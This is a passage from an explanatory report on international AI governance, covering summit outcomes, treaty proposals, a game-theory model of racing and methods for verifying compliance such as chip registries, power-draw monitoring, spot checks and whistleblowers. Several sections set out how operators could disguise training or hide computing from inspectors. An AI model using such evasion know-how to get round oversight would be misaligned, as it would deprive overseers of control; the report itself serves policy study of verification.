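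Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry did not describe a specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting either (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two countries have agreed to warn each other, but not to stop anything.

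### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On the day Finland published its call, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", citing the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. The day after that, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre, they called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

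Neither body can forbid anything, but a scientific panel can help governments reach an agreement by giving them a shared account of the facts, so they don't have to rely on their own companies or a rival country's. The panel will have difficulty getting evidence, because companies will probably show less to a panel that answers to nearly 200 governments than Anthropic showed METR.

### Britain's proposed G20 compact

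Common standards would be more demanding for states than exchanging information, even if they weren't legally binding. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to agree on such standards in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a forum of the largest economies. He first presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

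On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). One of his reasons is self-improvement, which CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying "has come a lot closer in recent months". But the three known elements are closer to the September call than to a limit on automated research, and none specifically addresses published weights.

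The compact has no result yet. The G20's leaders were due to meet in Miami later in December, with the United States in the chair. The American government had already told the other members what it opposed, and Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reports that it would press them not to create new oversight bodies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership on this but accepts that the plan needs both the United States and China.

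Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Waiting avoids passing a law that Britain might soon have to change. But if the talks fail, Britain will have lost a year or more, and it would be in a better position to ask other countries for rules if it had already imposed them itself. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British law could matter more than most countries' laws.

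Companies have also made promises. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III. LaCasse describes them as commitments to "responsible development" in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. No state has to enforce the principles, because they are pledges by companies.

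### Treaty designs

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join this Framework Convention on AI must keep their use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention doesn't regulate particular technologies, so it gives little guidance on whether a company may publish a model's weights or let AI train a successor.

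Campaigners want a treaty with specific prohibitions. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, but its organisers give examples. The table shows how four of these examples might apply to decisions on open release and AI self-improvement.

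| Example of a prohibition | Effect on published weights | Effect on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Would stop developers from publishing the best hacking models | Little, if the model stays inside the company |
| Deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction | Would cover a model that gives this help once users remove its safeguards | Little, unless internal use counts as deployment |
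| Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Hard to apply, because anyone with a copy can authorise it | Would ban full self-improvement but allow research that a person approves |
| Systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of them | Read literally, would ban almost all open release | Would require a reliable way to stop research agents |

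The last example has the same drafting problem as the American kill-switch bill. The organisers surely don't mean to ban small open models that summarise text, and one signatory is Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu, which develops GLM. A treaty would have to specify whether "terminate" applies to one running copy or to all of them.

The thresholds are also hard to apply. The organisers' hacking example would cover a model that can carry out a complete attack on well-defended critical infrastructure by itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro has completed attacks on simulated networks with fairly strong security, but governments could argue for months about whether those networks were defended well enough to count. Another part of the example covers models that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. That depends partly on the defenders, so a model could cross the threshold because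 hospitals, for example, had become slower at updating their computers.

The campaign describes red lines as things that should not be allowed "under any circumstances", so nobody would decide on exceptions. Enforcement would work at three levels. A treaty would set common rules, and national governments would license and audit advanced systems and punish companies that broke the rules. An independent international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that everyone complied. The organisers don't say what should happen to a state that broke the treaty. If the state itself wants the forbidden model, the consequences it faces would matter more than any fine on a company.

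The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster unless governments stop it, drafted a stricter agreement in 2025. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations and track the chips needed for such runs. The EU's threshold for extra safety duties is ten times higher, so most of the models that Europe now regulates would have been illegal to train. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

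MIRI's cap applies to a model before anyone can publish it or use it to build a successor, so it covers both open release and self-improvement. It would not affect capable models whose weights people have already downloaded. It would also stop companies from training new frontier models for medicine or science, which would be a large loss. That loss is reasonable if superintelligence is close and as dangerous as MIRI believes, but a government that is less sure of either has less restrictive options, such as testing before release. The ban on research is also much harder to define than the cap, since it might cover a mathematician looking for a faster way to train small models.

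The red lines campaign sought either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers launching them by the end of 2026. The September call comes closest, but its signatories agreed only to explore an institution.

The organisers answer doubters by citing earlier treaties. States agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 succeeded without the largest military powers, but it is a poor precedent for AI. Giving up landmines makes a country's own fields safer whatever the great powers do, whereas a country without a frontier developer gives up almost nothing by banning frontier training and is still exposed to the risks from everyone who continues it.

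### What each side wants

The American government objects mainly to global rules. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed worldwide regulation that could stifle AI, and in September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A bilateral alert channel is compatible with this view because it leaves each government free to do as it likes, whereas a global institution would let other countries judge American companies.

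China has been more favourable to common rules. In Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In November, he told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Goldstein suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American lead (*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). He may be right, since a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader. But a government can want to catch up and also fear losing control of AI, and Beijing would have to accept any shared limits too.

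The European Commission's president signed the September call, and the EU has its own reasons to want international standards. European law already imposes safety duties on developers that sell in the EU. If other countries adopted similar duties, the EU would no longer have to choose between weakening its rules and losing access to some models.

Poorer countries worry that rules could leave them with the dangers of AI and few of its benefits. Kenya and South Africa signed a call for governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI. A treaty that ended open release would hurt countries that rely on open weights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar objection by promising help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. A treaty on open release might need a comparable promise, such as guaranteed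 access to closed models and to people who can evaluate them.

### Why both might race

Anthropic would join a verified pause but thinks participants would have a very strong incentive to cheat, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". A simple game-theory model shows when that incentive would lead them to cheat.

Suppose states A and B can each slow down automated research or race ahead. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 10 points, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains a lead. Racing also creates a risk that people lose control of AI, which would harm both states equally. That risk is zero if both slow down, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. These numbers are invented, but one reckless racer could plausibly create most of the danger.

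In the first version, losing control takes 40 points from each state, four times as many as losing the race. If A races alone, its expected score is 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 4, and B's is −10 − 6 = −16. The table gives A's result first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 0, 0 | −16, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −16 | −8, −8 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with −8, although both would have preferred 0. This can happen even if each side fears losing control more than losing the race, because a disaster four times as bad as defeat, but with only a 15 percent chance, matters less than a certain advantage.

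Now suppose that losing control costs 100 points.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| **A races** | −5, −25 | −20, −20 |

A should now slow down if it expects B to slow down too. If A expects B to race, A still does slightly better by racing, because most of the danger is already there and A at least avoids falling behind. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 50 percent. The main obstacle is now distrust rather than greed. If losing control meant a loss of more than 200 points, each state would slow down whatever the other did, and they would hardly need a treaty.

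Detection can rescue even the first version. Suppose both states have agreed to slow down, and A cheats. If B finds out, it starts racing too and both end up with −8. Where d is the chance that B finds out in time, A expects:

4 × (1 − d) − 8 × d = 4 − 12d

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once d, the probability of detection, is above one third. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, although they would need to catch a larger share if a cheater kept its head start after being caught.

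The game leaves out that there are more than two serious developers, that companies don't always do what their governments want, and that the two states may disagree about the size of the danger. If Washington believes the first table and Beijing the second, Washington races and Beijing's best reply is to race as well. Restraint therefore requires both governments to fear the danger. This is a good reason to value the UN panel and the exchange of testing methods, which can't bind anyone but could bring the two governments' estimates closer together.

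Open release doesn't fit this game well, because publishing weights gives away a lead instead of building one. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so a limit on open release would fall mainly on them, while a limit on automated research at the frontier would fall mainly on American companies. In principle, China could accept the first limit in return for the United States accepting the second. Brookings lists open models and chip export controls among the issues that the US–China dialogue still has to address, and such a deal would probably involve both.

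## How compliance with an international agreement could be checked

An open release is generally visible to everyone but can't be undone. Self-improvement is generally harder to check because a company can hide it, though the company can still stop it. Inspectors would run into exceptions in both cases.

### What outsiders can already see

If a treaty banned companies from publishing dangerous models, a breach by a well-known developer would be obvious. Inspectors could download the files, test them and compare their hash with that of the version the developer had submitted for testing. Blame would be harder to assign if the weights appeared anonymously and the developer said they had been stolen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a duty to report breaches, so that a government that should have noticed one and stayed silent would also come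 under suspicion. But by then the weights would already be public, so the most useful check is whether the model passed its tests before publication.

AI self-improvement is partly visible. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and several months, and the largest data centres can be seen from space. But outsiders can't see what the chips are doing or whether a person or an AI system chose the experiments.

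Nuclear negotiators also found some activities easier to detect than others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in early 1963 over the number of on-site inspections under a complete test ban. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. That summer, the two governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both kept testing underground for decades. AI negotiators might be tempted to do the same by limiting open release and leaving automated research unrestricted.

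### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory these processors need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch had matched just 15 percent of the chips to particular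 sites, though it had looked only for large sites.

A registry would also miss smuggled chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses whether regulators could check a chip's location and whether doing so would be worth the cost. The report containing MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), recommends sting operations and monitoring of the black market, including repair businesses that could supply a hidden site.

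Satellites can find large unregistered data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plant that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One automated classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A state that deliberately hid its sites could keep larger ones from being detected, so Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put such sites under the sea.

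Cloud providers could report customers who rent a lot of computing power. This could start soon, because providers already know who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. It would help check developers who rent computing power abroad. IFP, an American think tank, cites a White House assertion that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. Reporting would miss developers with their own data centres and customers who split their work among several providers. It would also show how large a job is, but seldom what it is for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that reports by AI developers don't replace outside checks.

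### Finding out what the chips are doing

Security features built into chips could help inspectors check how the chips are used. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could keep a signed log of what the chip runs. Confidential Computing lets an inspector run an agreed test on a company's secret data and learn only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give inspectors the fullest view of what chips do. But they expect attackers could break the current versions, and a government may not trust chips from a rival country. Owners might have to replace insecure chips.

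Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, but the strongest versions need newly designed hardware. Power meters are simpler. They can detect training because the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training from ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own sensors. This is cheaper, but the operator controls the software that reads the sensors and could falsify the results. The outside probe avoids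 this problem but requires physical access to the chip.

One power meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, disguised training also needed roughly two to four times as much computing. However, the power readings were simulated, so the meter could perform worse in a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger it.

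Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing a site has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work could escape notice. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity, because some calculations use far less energy than others. With the strictest additional checks, such as re-running the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent of that capacity. If that figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide the work of 5,900 of them.

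### Inspectors and whistleblowers

On-site inspectors can count the machines, compare serial numbers with a registry, read logs and question staff. This needs little new technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "low-tech pathway" in which auditors use the company's own devices and secure rooms and agree to keep its secrets. Leading American companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An international inspector would need more independence than an auditor the company hires.

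Close inspection has precedents. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. No state has used this right, perhaps because that would mean publicly accusing another state.

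Even a secret data centre needs technicians and electricians as well as researchers, and any of them could report it to inspectors who don't know it exists. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to find hidden projects. He points to the US securities regulator as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer informants and their families asylum.

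Such a programme could start almost immediately. But it depends on people being willing to talk, and a government could choose loyal staff or threaten their relatives. It will also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

### Checking a 90-day wait

Suppose an agreement imposes the 90-day wait on AI companies. One of them finishes model B on 1 January and plans to train its successor, model C. Until 1 April, its researchers may use the older model A but not B. Customers and safety researchers may use B straight away.

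The company would first register B's hash and declare all its data centres, and inspectors would count the chips. They would also look for undeclared sites, because none of the later checks would detect research on a secret cluster.

During the wait, the company records which model did each research job. Inspectors re-run a random sample of the jobs with model A on a secure computer. If the answers differ, the company may have used model B. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the company must also save the settings needed to reproduce each answer. IFP lists such spot checks among the promising methods that aren't yet mature.

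Suppose the company declares 100,000 jobs and inspectors re-run 2,000, or 2 percent. If it secretly used B for *n* of them, and a re-run always reveals this, the chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Jobs that secretly used B | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 500 | more than 99.99% |

Random checks would almost certainly catch a company that used B every day, but would probably miss a few isolated uses. In the earlier example of two racing states, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed one third. Here, a company would have to run 21 secret jobs before its chance of being caught passed that level.

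Inspectors also have to check the permitted uses of B. An automated filter could search requests for signs of AI development, but many requests would be ambiguous. A customer who wants to speed up a weather forecast and an engineer working on model C could submit the same code with the same question. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know who asked and where the answer went.

Inspectors may find it easier to work backwards from C. On 1 April, they compare its training code and data with the 1 January versions and ask where each important change came from. Scher thinks reviewing training runs for new methods is especially valuable, because even researchers on a secret project would want to use the large, monitored data centres to apply what they had found. The evaluators Amodei wants embedded in companies could do much of this work.

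None of these checks would catch an engineer who asked B for an idea through a private customer account and then used it at work. Only the engineer or a colleague could reveal that. The wait would be much harder to check for an open-weight model, because staff could also run it on outside machines without leaving any record with the company.

If the company had declared all its computers, inspectors could be fairly confident that B hadn't done most of the research or produced much of C's training data, but not that B had contributed no ideas. The first finding matters more for preventing a runaway loop, because that requires AI to do most of the work.

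### Better methods from a handful of chips

A broader agreement might also restrict research into better training methods, which would be much harder to check. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

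However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so researchers need bigger tests, which are easier to detect, to find the useful ones. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. He guesses that a ban would cut their total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors would obey the law. That figure is speculative, and a state running a secret programme could protect its researchers from prosecution.

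AI systems that can do AI research themselves would remove the need for rare experts. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, which it could download if the weights were open. An agreement on self-improvement might therefore have to limit the open release of models that are good at AI research, even if they were no help to hackers.

### Nuclear material and biological weapons

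The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes by measuring plutonium and enriched uranium and comparing the amounts with each country's records. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors.

| | Nuclear material | Biological agents | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could count | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Very little, because organisms reproduce | Advanced chips |
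| How much is enough | Kilograms | A small sample that someone can grow | Thousands of chips for a frontier model, perhaps eight for a new method |
| Legitimate uses | Electricity, medicine, research | Vaccines, medicine, research | Most uses of AI |

Frontier training requires large numbers of chips, which, like nuclear material, are physical and hard to make. Inspectors can therefore keep accounts of chips as the IAEA does of nuclear material. Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's framework into one that separates checking what a country has declared from searching for what it hasn't. A weakness in either part undermines the whole system. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where it regularly inspected declared sites but missed a secret weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War.

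The comparison with plutonium fails when inspectors want to know how chips were used in the past. They can weigh plutonium again a year later, but a chip that ran a forbidden experiment last month looks the same as one that didn't, so they can't tell the two apart without reliable logs. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes much less.

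Weights and research ideas are more like biological agents, because people can reproduce them from a single copy or a tiny sample and use them for good or harm. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned much about it from a scientist who defected in 1989, which supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers. Negotiations to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets.

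An agreement on frontier training could therefore rely on something like nuclear inspections. An agreement on small-scale research would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, with a clear prohibition but little chance of catching a careful violator.

### If an agreement came before the tools

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that states could, with serious effort, verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. By IFP's count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on verification technology in August 2026. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers.

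States could make a cruder agreement before then. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that physical inspection can often replace technical tools that aren't ready. The forum writer David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty made today to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres. Inspectors can more easily check that a building is using almost no electricity than find out what its computers are doing. But a shutdown would stop hospitals and businesses from using the models that run there. Better tools would let inspectors allow these uses while preventing forbidden training.

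Inspection may also become harder the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips. If the rival secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have much more computing power, so the leader would have less time to discover the violation and respond.

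In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unattractive from the start. These figures depend on assumptions about catastrophe risk and national interests that nobody can measure well. But the basic mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a long pause should also limit the growth in chips.

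Governments can do some of the preparation for verification before they agree on any limits. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wants countries to invest now in verification hardware for a future deal between the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, explores how the two countries could cooperate on verification. Joint development would help because neither government is likely to trust equipment the other designed alone.

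### Secrets and the inspectors' power

An inspector who can copy a model's weights can give a rival country the whole model. Even a short description of a new training method could be worth a lot of money. Data centres may also do military or intelligence work that a government won't show to foreign inspectors. Gan's model of such agreements leaves out this loss of secrecy, so it probably makes them look easier to sustain than they would be.

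Inspectors could work on sealed computers that release only a short answer, such as whether a training run broke the rules. IFP also suggests an AI inspector that would examine secret code, report whether it had found a breach and then have its memory wiped. Both sides would have to trust the inspector's software and make sure nobody could trick it. The locations of AI computers are less sensitive than model weights. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although that information could have helped an attacker.

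The inspecting body could also become dangerous. It would know what every major developer was building, and some proposals would let it disable chips remotely. Its staff could favour one country's companies or block research for political reasons. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would reduce abuse, but a party could use its vote to protect a violator by delaying a response.

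Scher warns that governments could use verification for political repression and surveillance. The danger depends on the method. A confidential line for whistleblowers intrudes on few people, but a filter that reads every request to an AI model could expose users' private conversations. To find experiments that use only eight chips, inspectors would have to monitor universities and small firms as well as the leading developers. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips, partly to prevent such overreach. This limit protects most people's privacy but exempts much of the research that could make the next model more capable.
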